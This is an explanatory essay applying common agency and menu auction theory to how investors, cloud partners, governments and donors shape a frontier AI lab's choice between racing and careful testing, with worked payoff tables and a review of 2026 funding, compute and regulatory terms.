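# Common agency models of how investors, governments and donors influence a frontier AI developer

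## Background: one lab, several parties trying to influence it

In common agency, several parties independently offer incentives to the same decision-maker. Economists call the decision-maker the agent and the parties the principals. A common agent could be a sales broker who works for several manufacturers, a firm that answers to two regulators, or a legislator with more than one donor. Each principal would like a different decision, and none controls what the others offer. The theory dates from 1986 and is about what the agent does and who ends up with the money.

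A frontier AI lab, a company building the most capable AI models, is in much the same position. Suppose one has to decide how fast to develop its next model. An investor wants revenue early. A cloud partner supplies the computing power and earns more when the lab uses more of it. A government wants the model but also wants time to test it. A donor who worries about catastrophic accidents would prefer an even longer delay. The lab can choose from three schedules: fast (six months, with hardly any safety testing), measured (a year, with full testing) and slow (two years). Choosing the fast schedule is racing, which means speeding up capability development at the expense of safety work or caution.

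The table gives each party's stake in units of, say, $100 million. The numbers are as imaginary as the lab.

| | Fast | Measured | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Cloud partner | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Government | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Safety donor | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of the four | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| Lab's own cost | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Joint surplus | 13 | 18 | 10 |

The first four rows show gross payoffs, which are what each action by the lab is worth to a principal before any payment to the lab. To influence the lab, a principal draws up an offer schedule, which lists a payment for each action the lab might take. The investor might promise 4 for fast, 1 for measured and nothing for slow. If the lab then chooses measured, the investor pays 1 and has a net payoff of 7 − 1 = 6. Payments can also take forms other than cash, such as a discount on computing power or a government contract, and these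 count at whatever they are worth to the lab.

Bernheim and Whinston (1986) formalized this in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* for any number of principals and any finite list of actions. Principal i gets a gross payoff gᵢ(s) from action s and offers fᵢ(s) for it, so its net payoff is nᵢ(s) = gᵢ(s) − fᵢ(s). The agent bears a cost d(s), in money terms, and picks the action that maximizes its own payoff, Σfᵢ(s) − d(s). When the agent's payoff is added to the principals' net payoffs, the offers cancel because the agent receives what the principals pay. The total is the joint surplus, Σgᵢ(s) − d(s), shown in the last row of the table.

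The cost d(s) includes expenses and whatever the lab's leaders and staff dislike about an action, measured by the payment they would want for putting up with it. The slow schedule has the lowest cost in that row, so the lab would choose it if no one made an offer, and would race only if someone paid it to.

### Investors, regulators and the right to refuse

Investors and regulators have different relationships with a lab. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) classifies such relationships by how the agent came to hold the decision. Agency is delegated when several parties voluntarily hand a decision to the same agent, as manufacturers do with a shared broker. It is intrinsic when the decision was the agent's from the start and affects other people, who then try to influence it. The paper's examples of intrinsic agency include a firm that pays tax to both a state and the federal government,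 and a brand manager who reports to both the marketing and the finance vice-president.

Later authors draw the line more practically, by which offers the agent may refuse. In *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2025), agency is delegated if the agent can accept any subset of the offers, and intrinsic if it must accept all of them or none. *A complete characterization of equilibria in an intrinsic common agency screening game* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2018) gives the example of a polluting utility. An environmental agency wants it to produce less, a public-utility commission wants it to produce more, and the utility must accept both sets of terms or leave the market.

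Under this later definition, a prospective investor is a clear case of delegated agency because the lab can decline the money and look elsewhere, while two regulators with authority over the same lab are a clear case of intrinsic agency. Real parties can be harder to classify. A government that only wants to buy the lab's models is making an offer the lab can refuse, whatever powers its other departments have. An investor whose money the lab has already spent may hold rights that the lab can no longer decline. So a lab probably faces a mixture of the two cases, but Martimort and his co-authors solve them separately.

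The right to refuse limits threats. Under delegated agency, a lab will reject any offer that would charge it for its choice, so no offer includes a negative payment. A regulator can impose negative payments through fines. Bernheim and Whinston's auction model can represent these fines by changing the baseline. A regulator that can fine the lab up to 5 is equivalent to one that charges the lab 5 whatever it does and then offers rebates for the actions the regulator prefers.

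How much the difference between delegated and intrinsic agency changes the outcome depends on the game. *Market Participation under Delegated and Intrinsic Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2008) studies two sellers and a buyer with private information, and finds that competition is more intense when the buyer can choose to deal with just one of them. For another class of games, Martimort and Stole found that every equilibrium output under intrinsic agency is also an equilibrium output under delegated agency, though the surplus is divided differently. If a lab's situation resembled that class, its freedom to refuse investors might affect its finances more than its release dates.

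Shareholders who disagree with one another still count as one principal if they have a procedure for deciding together, as Bernheim and Whinston pointed out for public companies. The investor in the table could therefore be thousands of voting shareholders, whereas a cloud partner that negotiates its own contract is a separate principal. A principal whose offer the agent declines may hire somebody else, but Bernheim and Whinston set that possibility aside as too complex for their model. This is a large omission for AI, where an investor that one lab turns away can fund its rival.

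### Efficient for the parties, or good for everyone

In the table, the measured schedule has the highest joint surplus, 18, so it is efficient for the parties. If the lab chose fast instead, the surplus would be 13, and the five parties could in principle switch to measured and share the gain of 5 so that nobody lost. "Efficient" has this meaning in nearly all of the theory. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997) state explicitly in *Common Agency and Coordination* that they mean efficient for the principals and the agent together.

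People outside that group can still lose. Suppose the new model exposes the public to accidents and misuse, and the government's payoff leaves out part of the damage. The omitted damage is 20 under the fast schedule, 12 under the measured one and 2 under the slow one. Subtracting these amounts from the joint surplus gives totals of −7, 6 and 8. The slow schedule is now best for society, although it gives the lab and its four principals 8 less than the measured one. Bargaining among those five would not lead them to choose it, because the people who bear the omitted damage have made no offer.

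The two problems call for different remedies, though they are easy to confuse because a lab that races looks like a failure of both. Better coordination among the principals helps when they are stuck on an action that is bad for them as a group. If the action suits them but harms others, better coordination does nothing for those others and may make things worse. In Bernheim and Whinston's own example, competing firms hire the same marketing agent. Each firm designs its commission independently, without any agreement, yet the agent chooses the marketing effort that maximises the firms' total profit, which is efficient for the firms but also collusive.

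How badly groups without a lobby fare can depend on seemingly minor technical assumptions. In the standard model, every party's payoff is linear in money, so an extra dollar is worth the same to a poor person as to a rich one. Dixit and colleagues noted that a government in such a model, if it can transfer money efficiently, will push groups without a lobby down to the minimum they can live on. They thought this was unrealistic, which is partly why they built a more general version.

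### From construction bids to lobbying

Bernheim and Whinston began with government construction contracts. A contractor bidding for a large project may quote separate prices for the whole job, for parts of it, and for different specifications. They called this a menu auction. Bidders submit their offer schedules at the same time, the auctioneer picks the action it likes best, and each bidder pays what it offered for that action. They saw that the same mathematics covers cases without an auction, which they called economic influence. For example, regular diners tip a waiter for quick service, parents let a university admissions office know they might donate, and a regulator may go easy on an industry that could employ him after he retires.

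That paper appeared in February 1986, and *Common Agency* followed in July. The two differ mainly in what the principals can see. In the February paper, they see the agent's action and pay for it directly, and there is always an equilibrium in which the agent's choice is efficient for the parties. In the July paper, they see only results, which depend partly on luck. Competition between them then usually makes the outcome worse in exactly those cases where being unable to see the action would have left them worse off even if they had cooperated.

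Political economists took up the auction version of the model. In *Protection For Sale*, Grossman and Helpman (1992) replaced the auctioneer with politicians who sell import protection, and the bidders with industry lobbies. Because these politicians care about voters' welfare as well as contributions, they still give some weight to the interests of people without a lobby. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, fitted the model to American trade protection in 1983 and estimated that the government gave welfare between 50 and 88 times the weight of contributions, which they found surprisingly high.

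That estimate should not be applied to AI companies, but the mechanism behind it could apply to them. If a lab's leaders care about harm to outsiders, racing costs the lab more, which would show in the cost row of the table. If the imaginary lab counted half of the outside damage as its own, the joint surplus would be 3 for fast, 12 for measured and 9 for slow, so the measured schedule would still come first. The slow schedule would overtake it only if the lab counted more than four-fifths of the damage. In this example, a moderately conscientious lab does not fix the problem, but anyone who wanted it to race would have to pay it much more.

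Economists have since applied the theory well beyond trade policy. Martimort and Stole call the efficient equilibrium of the February paper a workhorse and list applications in public finance, industrial organisation, environmental economics and the design of auctions for bundles of goods.

### Frontier labs in the formal literature

Economists who model frontier labs usually give each lab a single objective. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to advance. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Disaster has no other effect in the model, but Fudenberg and Koh remark that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they counted any of society's losses. The labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly weigh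 a commercial prize against the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake.

These models are built to study rivalry, which a common agency model with one lab cannot do. However, they leave out who set the lab's goals, and at what price. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rates at which capability adds to profit are fixed. In practice, a lab may want speed partly because its backers paid for it, on terms that another party could have outbid. An observer who watched the lab in the table race might conclude that it likes racing, when its own costs favour the slow schedule and it races because of the offers. The distinction matters for policy because a tax, a subsidy or a rival offer can change the offers a lab receives but not a fixed objective.

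*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The paper finds that the company may invest too little in safety because it is not fully compensated for the surplus that safety creates. An offer schedule is one way to provide that compensation, but the paper models a supply chain in which no one bids to influence the provider's choices.

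In recent AI research, *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the term "common agency" with a language model as the agent. The principals are alignment objectives, each of which adds its own incentive at every step as the model generates text. The paper cites Bernheim and Whinston but does not model the funding or regulation of a company.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published paper that solves a common agency model with a frontier lab as the agent. Any application of the theory to labs is therefore an inference from general theorems, and it could fail if the parties have less hold over the lab than the theorems require. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a 2024 research agenda, suggested that labs might have removed themselves from their investors' influence so successfully that what investors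 want hardly matters. Settling whether this is true requires examining the terms of actual deals.

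## What investors, cloud partners, governments and donors offer a lab

The terms of several of the largest deals became public in 2026, when Amazon reported its investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing. With some work, researchers can turn these contracts into offer schedules, but the schedules will be incomplete because the companies redacted many of the conditions.

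The conditions attached to an offer matter more than its size. If a principal promised the imaginary lab 10 whether it chose fast, measured or slow, the lab would be richer but would make the same choice, because only differences in payment between actions can change that choice. Headline figures also overstate what the offers are worth to the lab, because most of the money is given in exchange for something. An investor who pays $1 billion for shares worth $1 billion provides cash the lab may badly need, but doesn't make the lab $1 billion richer.

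### Amazon's $50 billion commitment to OpenAI

Amazon agreed on February 27, 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it had to buy $15 billion of preferred stock on March 31, subject to closing conditions. It must buy another $35 billion once OpenAI meets specified milestones or lists its shares in the United States. The commitment lapses at the end of 2028. Until a listing, Amazon may buy any of the remaining shares at any time.

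The contract, published as Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event", but the definition is redacted. OpenAI must report the event within two business days, and Amazon then has five business days to pay. OpenAI therefore reports the milestone it gains from, although either company can go to court to enforce the deal.

While the two were still negotiating, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches human abilities. The report relied on three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives. It was right about the listing, but the AGI condition remains unconfirmed. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign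 that the deal has no AGI clause. The remark is weak evidence, because a deal could release money when AGI is reached and still continue afterwards.

The offer rewards OpenAI for reaching a capability before 2029 if that is the hidden milestone, or for doing whatever increases sales if the milestone is a sales figure. Either way, the deadline adds some pressure for speed, but probably not much, because OpenAI had 34 months and a lab on the imaginary example's two-year slow schedule could still release its model and go public in time.

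The fixed price of about $688 a share further weakens OpenAI's incentive to reach the milestone. If the shares are worth more than that by late 2028, Amazon has good reason to buy them anyway, and reaching the milestone only gets OpenAI paid earlier. If they are worth less, only the milestone or a listing can force Amazon to pay. The milestone therefore matters most to OpenAI when the company is doing badly, which is perhaps also when it would be most tempted to cut corners. Because Amazon might buy without the milestone being reached, a completed purchase would not show that OpenAI had reached it.

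Amazon's offer to OpenAI also ends if a collaboration agreement that the companies signed on the same day terminates. That agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell who could end it or why. Other conditions, which are redacted, concern the commercial contracts and an unidentified "Specified Event". All of these conditions can reduce the offer to nothing, but none of the published terms lets Amazon fine OpenAI for a choice Amazon dislikes.

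Alongside the investment, Amazon announced that OpenAI would expand an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI also committed to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. (A large nuclear plant produces about 1 gigawatt.) In the theory's terms, Amazon's profit on this contract is part of its gross payoff, and the investment is part of its offer. Amazon can afford to pay for OpenAI's growth partly because that growth fills Amazon's data centres.

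### Amazon's and Google's offers to Anthropic

In April 2026 Amazon said it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more "tied to certain commercial milestones", on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. Within days, Google committed $10 billion in cash and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

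The contracts attached to Anthropic's listing documents suggest that "performance targets" refer to revenue rather than the performance of AI models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, went through all 33 attachments and found that Google can tie its $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue. The published contracts black out the targets, as well as the units of computing capacity on which Amazon's money depends.

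In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors analyzes Amazon's quarterly report and describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing power to Anthropic and closes 30 months after Anthropic lists its shares. This appears to be the same $20 billion that Amazon tied to "commercial milestones". If so, releasing the money depends largely on Amazon, and Anthropic's part is to be ready for the chips. Anthropic could use them to train its next model sooner, but also to serve customers or run safety tests, so the offer is only loosely linked to racing.

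Google's revenue condition is more closely linked to speed, but how closely depends on the revenue target, which the companies withheld. Suppose a principal offers the imaginary lab 4 if revenue reaches a target, and nobody else offers anything. The lab's own costs are 3 for the fast schedule, 2 for the measured one and 1 for the third. If both the fast and measured schedules would reach the target, the lab is left with 1, 2 and −1, so it chooses measured. If the target is higher and only the fast schedule would reach it, the lab is left with 1, −2 and −1, so it races. Because the same offer can lead to either choice, nobody outside the deal can say whether Google's $30 billion pays Anthropic to race.

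Revenue is easy to check because auditors already examine it. Rewarding revenue also encourages speed less directly than rewarding a capability milestone would, because a lab can raise revenue by selling an existing model to more customers, and an unreliable model may sell badly.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested a total of $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June, with $15 billion of the $20 billion facility still available. Google also has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price, and any purchase would reduce the amount remaining under a linked financing agreement. Anthropic had reported no exercise of the option as of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). An investor who pays the same price as the public gives the lab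 little beyond the cash.

An offer can be worth much less to a lab than its face amount. In April, Anthropic got the $10 billion it wanted from Google by selling shares at a valuation of $350 billion, a price that in hindsight heavily favoured Google. By June, Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion (Fortune, 2026), so investors then valued Google's new shares at more than twice what it had paid.

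Amazon and Google cannot vote for a faster schedule. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that both hold nonvoting shares, with ownership capped at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Their influence has to come from the conditions on their money or from the computing power they sell.

### Computing power as payment and as debt

Anthropic has promised to pay its cloud partners far more than they have promised to invest. Its minimum purchases are about $121.3 billion from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the capacity arrives. In return, it gets up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 from Google (Axios, *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*). Much of this capacity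 is for later models. When Anthropic (2026) announced a deal in April for several gigawatts of Google's chips, it expected the first of them to come online in 2027.

A fixed bill does not by itself favour racing. Subtracting 5 from the imaginary lab's payoff under every schedule leaves the ranking unchanged. The bill matters if the lab could run out of money, because two years without a new model might leave it unable to pay. The cost row of the table omits this risk of the slow schedule. The Google and Amazon minimums together average about $27.5 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or $32.6 billion at an annual rate, and it was growing very fast. That growth makes the bill affordable, so a lab that has signed such contracts has a strong reason to keep growing, even if no investor mentions a release date.

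Suppliers also offer credit and guarantees. Broadcom, which makes chips with Google, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent. Rijo found that the notes bear 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". The higher rate is a penalty, unlike anything in the published part of Amazon's deal with OpenAI, and it gives Broadcom some of the power to impose a loss that the theory associates with regulators. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google has guaranteed up to $44 billion of rent on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion in September 2025, as a way of selling its AI chips. A guarantee costs Google nothing unless a tenant fails to pay, yet it can make new capacity much easier to finance.

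A supplier can also hurt a lab by ending its contract. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and Cape Fear Advisors noted that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic could not replace the capacity quickly, cancellation would cost it as much as a large fine. Cloud partners also have leverage over sales because their online marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

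A partner that owns a stake in the lab may be reluctant to use this power. Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion on September 30, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has agreed to spend with it. Crippling Anthropic would destroy a good part of that value, so Amazon could probably make only small threats believable.

### What governments offer and what they can take away

Procurement is the closest thing a government has to an investor's offer. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. The department judges the work and decides how much to buy, and its 2026 dispute with Anthropic put more of the lab's business at risk than just the contract. Each contract is tiny next to Google's $30 billion, but it also helps the lab's reputation, since other agencies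 may take it as a sign that the supplier is sound.

Government permission can be worth more to a lab than money. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, is building a data centre campus that OpenAI is due to use. The campus needs American chips, which require an export licence. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. The licence went to OpenAI's partner. Its conditions concern access to the chips and do not require OpenAI to test its models more carefully.

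Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The European Commission can also demand documents and run its own evaluations. A lab must comply or keep the model out of the EU, which makes this a case of intrinsic agency.

Article 101 of the same Act backs the duty to test with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which the Commission can impose from August 2026. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 only matched that of the first, 3% of the year's total would be almost $1 billion. If the lab thought it had a one in four chance of being caught skipping tests, a $1 billion fine would amount to an expected loss of about $250 million. The Commission can also order a model off the European market,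 which might be the larger threat to a lab with many European customers. By comparison, California's 2025 frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, less than Anthropic earned in 20 minutes in early 2026.

### What donors offer

In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the money. The published terms tied no payment to a safety result, so the grant was a nearly flat offer schedule. The foundation's influence came from having a vote on the board and seeing the lab from inside. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

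No donor seems to have publicly offered a leading lab anything similar in 2025 or 2026. The scale of funding has changed too much, with Amazon's $35 billion more than 1,100 times the 2017 grant. Donors who worry about AI have mostly paid researchers outside the labs. In early 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical safety research on which it planned to spend about $40 million. Labs can use the results and may value these researchers' good opinion when hiring, but they receive both whatever schedule they choose.

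Charities own part of Anthropic, but Rijo found that two of them had signed irrevocable proxies that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote their shares. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, by contrast, came with a vote at the lab.

### Which offers depend on safety

None of these investors, suppliers or donors has publicly promised a lab money for making a model safer or for delaying one that is not ready. The blacked-out terms might contain such a condition, and "Specified Event" could cover almost anything, but there is no evidence of one. In the known terms, the incentive for safety comes mainly from European and Californian law, which penalizes labs that neglect it.

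The only condition in these deals based directly on capability is the unconfirmed AGI clause. Google's payments depend on revenue, Amazon's facility for Anthropic is tied to deliveries of computing power, and Amazon's $35 billion for OpenAI depends at least partly on a listing. Better models help a lab meet all of these conditions, so investors may still be paying for speed, but it could also meet them in other ways.

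A listing brings in a large group of new investors who set no milestones. Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees, more than the $45 billion that Google and Amazon still had on conditional offer by the figures above. Buyers will pay according to what they expect the company to earn, so a lab preparing to list has reason to look as if it is growing quickly and to avoid an accident just before the sale.

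Real donors may want caution at least as much as the donor in the imaginary example does, but a donor's gross payoff from caution doesn't affect the lab until someone makes the lab an offer based on it.

| Offer | Currency | Condition | Who can verify it | Loss the principal can impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to OpenAI, $15 billion | Cash for shares | Closing conditions, March 2026 | Both companies | None known |
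| Amazon to OpenAI, $35 billion | Cash for shares | Undisclosed milestone, US listing or Amazon's own choice, by end of 2028 | OpenAI reports the milestone; a listing is public | Offer ends if the collaboration agreement does |
| Amazon to Anthropic, $5 billion | Cash for shares | No later milestone known | Both companies | None known |
| Amazon to Anthropic, up to $20 billion | Cash for notes or shares | Delivery of computing power | Both companies | Worse supply or sales terms, at a cost to its own stake |
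| Google to Anthropic, $10 billion | Cash for shares | No later milestone known | Both companies | None known |
| Google to Anthropic, $30 billion | Cash | Undisclosed revenue targets | Auditors | Withholding the money |
| Google to Anthropic, option on up to $10 billion | Cash for shares at the listing price | Listing and Google's own choice | Public | None known |
| Broadcom to Anthropic, up to $42 billion | Credit for chip rent | Chip lease | Both companies | 13% interest instead of 9% on notes issued during a breach |
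| US Defense Department to four labs, up to $200 million each | Contract and reputation | Useful work for national security | The department | Lost contracts and damage to other business |
| US Commerce Department to G42, OpenAI's partner | Permission to buy chips | Security and reporting | The department | Refusing or withdrawing permission |
| EU to developers of the most capable models | Access to the European market | Testing and other duties | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; removal from the market |
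| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, $30 million (2017) | Cash | No safety result; came with a board seat | The foundation, through the board | A vote against management |

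## How a menu auction works and why its outcome can be efficient

Suppose a donor offered a lab money for caution while an investor offered it money for speed. Bernheim and Whinston's menu auction model predicts what the lab would choose and what each party would pay. Two principals are enough to show how the model works, so this example leaves out the government and the cloud partner for now.

The lab can hold back its next model, develop it at a measured pace with full testing, or race. It has no costs or preferences of its own, so d(s) is zero for every action. The gross payoffs are again in units of $100 million.

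| | Hold | Measured | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Donor | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Joint surplus | 9 | 13 | 10 |

The investor most prefers racing and the donor most prefers holding, but both also value the measured schedule, which has the highest joint surplus. If only the investor could pay, a token payment would be enough to get the lab to race, because the lab does not care either way. Once the donor can pay too, the investor has to offer more to get a race.

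### What it costs to move the lab

The two offer schedules and the lab's choice form an equilibrium if neither principal could do better by changing its own schedule while the other's stayed the same.

Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2008), in *Is Protection Really for Sale?*, start from the least a principal must pay to get each action. Suppose the donor has offered 6 for holding, 3 for measured and nothing for racing. Without the investor, the lab would hold and collect 6. To get the measured schedule, the investor has to make up the gap between that 6 and the 3 already on offer, which takes 3. Racing takes the full 6. If F₋ᵢ(s) is the total that everyone except principal i offers for action s, then the price of s to principal i is

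max [F₋ᵢ(s′) − d(s′)] − [F₋ᵢ(s) − d(s)],

where s′ ranges over all the actions.

The investor then subtracts these prices from its payoffs. The measured schedule leaves it 7 − 3 = 4, racing leaves it 10 − 6 = 4, and holding leaves it nothing. The most it can keep is therefore 4, and paying 3 for the measured schedule is one way to do so.

Bernheim and Whinston proved that a set of offers and an action s⁰ form an equilibrium exactly when they meet four conditions. F(s) is the total of all offers.

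1. No offer is negative: fᵢ(s) ≥ 0.
2. The lab can do no better than s⁰: F(s⁰) − d(s⁰) ≥ F(s) − d(s) for every s.
3. No principal and the lab could do better as a pair, given what the others offer: gᵢ(s⁰) + F₋ᵢ(s⁰) − d(s⁰) ≥ gᵢ(s) + F₋ᵢ(s) − d(s) for every i and s.
4. For each principal, there is an action that the lab likes as much as s⁰ and for which that principal offers nothing.

If the third condition failed, some principal could pay the lab slightly more to take a different action and still be better off. The fourth condition rules out overpaying. A principal that offered something for each of the lab's best actions could reduce all those offers by the same small amount, and the lab would still make the same choice. Dixit and colleagues describe the same property from the agent's side. The agent ends up with exactly what it could get if any one principal offered nothing and the rest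 kept their schedules.

### Truthful offers

These conditions leave a lot of freedom. The investor pays only for the action the lab takes, so many different offers for the other actions would serve it equally well. Bernheim and Whinston therefore concentrate on schedules they call truthful, which have the form

fᵢ(s) = max [gᵢ(s) − nᵢ, 0].

Here nᵢ is a constant, the principal's final net payoff. A truthful principal offers what each action is worth to it minus nᵢ, or nothing if that amount is negative. Imai and colleagues call such offers "regret free", because the principal does equally well from every action it would pay for. The term "truthful" is slightly misleading, because the schedule reveals that the investor values racing at 3 more than measured, but not that it would have paid as much as 7 for measured.

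In the example, the investor's net payoff is 4 and the donor's is 3. These are the full schedules:

| | Hold | Measured | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor offers | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Donor offers | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Lab receives | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Investor would keep | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Donor would keep | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The lab receives 6 whichever action it takes, so its own income gives it no reason to prefer the measured schedule. But if it raced, the donor would be left with nothing, when it could have kept almost 3 by adding a cent to its offer for the measured schedule. If the lab held, the investor would have the same reason to add a cent. The measured schedule is the only choice that leaves neither of them with a reason to do so. Bernheim and Whinston note that in equilibrium the lab always breaks a tie in favour of the action with the highest joint surplus, and they attribute the tie itself to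 the assumption that money is infinitely divisible.

The donor pays only because the investor offers 6 for racing, even though the investor never pays that amount. If the investor offered 3 for the measured schedule and nothing for racing, the donor could withdraw its offer and still get the measured schedule. Someone who saw only the payments would see the investor and the donor each giving 3 for the measured schedule, and wouldn't know that the investor had also offered 6 for racing.

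A principal loses nothing by being truthful, whatever the others do. Bernheim and Whinston's Theorem 1 states that every principal's set of best responses contains a truthful schedule. The proof starts with any best response, where s⁰ is the action that the lab chooses and nᵢ is the principal's net payoff from it. It then replaces that schedule with the truthful one that offers the same amount for s⁰. If the lab still chooses s⁰, the principal still gets nᵢ. If the lab switches to another action, the new schedule must offer more for that action than the old one did, so the new offer is above zero. A truthful principal gets exactly nᵢ from any action for which its offer is above zero, so it does as well as before in this case too.

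Dixit and colleagues think principals might naturally settle on truthful offers, since they lose nothing by making them and the result is efficient. Imai and colleagues see no obvious reason for a principal to shape its offers this way in a model where everyone moves once and the lab never chooses at random. Their doubt is reasonable, because Theorem 1 shows only that truthful offers do a principal no harm, not that any principal would insist on them. Other equilibria exist, and some are inefficient. But Bernheim and Whinston also proved that no group of principals can profit by jointly abandoning a truthful equilibrium under an agreement its members would keep (see "Inefficient equilibria and which outcome people actually reach").

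### Why the lab chooses the efficient action

In every truthful equilibrium, the agent takes an action that maximises joint surplus (Theorem 2). To prove this, let G(s) be the sum of the principals' gross payoffs and N the sum of their net payoffs at the chosen action s⁰.

- Because the offers are truthful, fᵢ(s) ≥ gᵢ(s) − nᵢ for every action, with equality at s⁰.
- Adding up over the principals, F(s) ≥ G(s) − N for every action, and F(s⁰) = G(s⁰) − N.
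- The lab chose s⁰, so F(s⁰) − d(s⁰) ≥ F(s) − d(s).
- Therefore G(s⁰) − N − d(s⁰) ≥ G(s) − N − d(s). Cancelling N leaves G(s⁰) − d(s⁰) ≥ G(s) − d(s), so no action has a higher joint surplus than s⁰.

The principals have, in effect, sold the lab the whole surplus for a fixed charge of N, so the lab serves everyone's joint interest by maximizing its own payoff. It doesn't need to care about the investor or the donor, or know what anything is worth to them, because it only has to add up the offers.

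Bernheim and Whinston considered this half of the theorem unsurprising. They were more struck by the other half, which says that a truthful equilibrium always exists, even when the agent has only a few very different options. They also expected readers to worry about free riding. A lab's decision affects all its principals at once, so each might leave the others to pay. In a truthful equilibrium this doesn't happen. If the donor cut its offer for the measured option from 3 to 2, the lab would get only 5 from that option, so it would hold or race instead. Neither would leave the donor with more than the 3 it already had.

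Efficiency doesn't require full truthfulness. Martimort and Stole (2008), in *Selecting Equilibria in Common Agency Games*, study two principals who pay an agent to produce a public good, with offers that change smoothly with the quantity. They find that the offers need to match the principals' values only for small changes around the quantity the agent produces. A lab's backers might meet this condition if they paid for testing by the month. It is harder to see how they would meet it with an all-or-nothing payment, like the $30 billion that Google will give Anthropic only if revenue reaches a target.

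### Who gains when principals disagree

With two principals and a lab that has no costs, each principal's net payoff is the total surplus minus what the lab and the other principal could produce on their own. The total surplus is 13. The donor and the lab could produce 9 without the investor, by holding, so the investor keeps 13 − 9 = 4. The investor and the lab could produce 10 without the donor, so the donor keeps 13 − 10 = 3.

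The investor pays 9 − 6 = 3, the amount the donor loses when the lab moves from hold to measured. The donor pays 10 − 7 = 3, the amount the investor loses when the lab doesn't race. These payments give the same net payoffs as the Groves–Clarke mechanism, a scheme for making public decisions in which participants report their values and each pays for the loss that its report causes the others. Under that scheme, each participant does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. In a menu auction, each party pays what it offered, so it has to know the others' values to work out how much it can keep. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, count this need to guess at other bids among the format's drawbacks. Governments still use the format. Chile, for example, bought milk for its schools by taking sealed bids and paying the winners what they had asked.

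The lab receives whatever the principals don't keep. If sᴬ is the action that principal A likes best and sᴮ the one that B likes best, the lab's income is

g_A(sᴬ) + g_B(sᴮ) − G(s⁰).

In this example, the formula gives 10 + 9 − 13 = 6. It measures conflict because it is the total the two principals would get if each could have its favourite action, minus the total they get from the action they have to share. The lab therefore earns more when its principals disagree more.

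| | Lab's choice | Investor pays | Donor pays | Lab receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Measured | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Racing is worth 12 to the investor | Measured | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| The lab would enjoy racing, by an amount worth 1 | Measured | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Measured is not available | Race | 9 | 0 | 9 |
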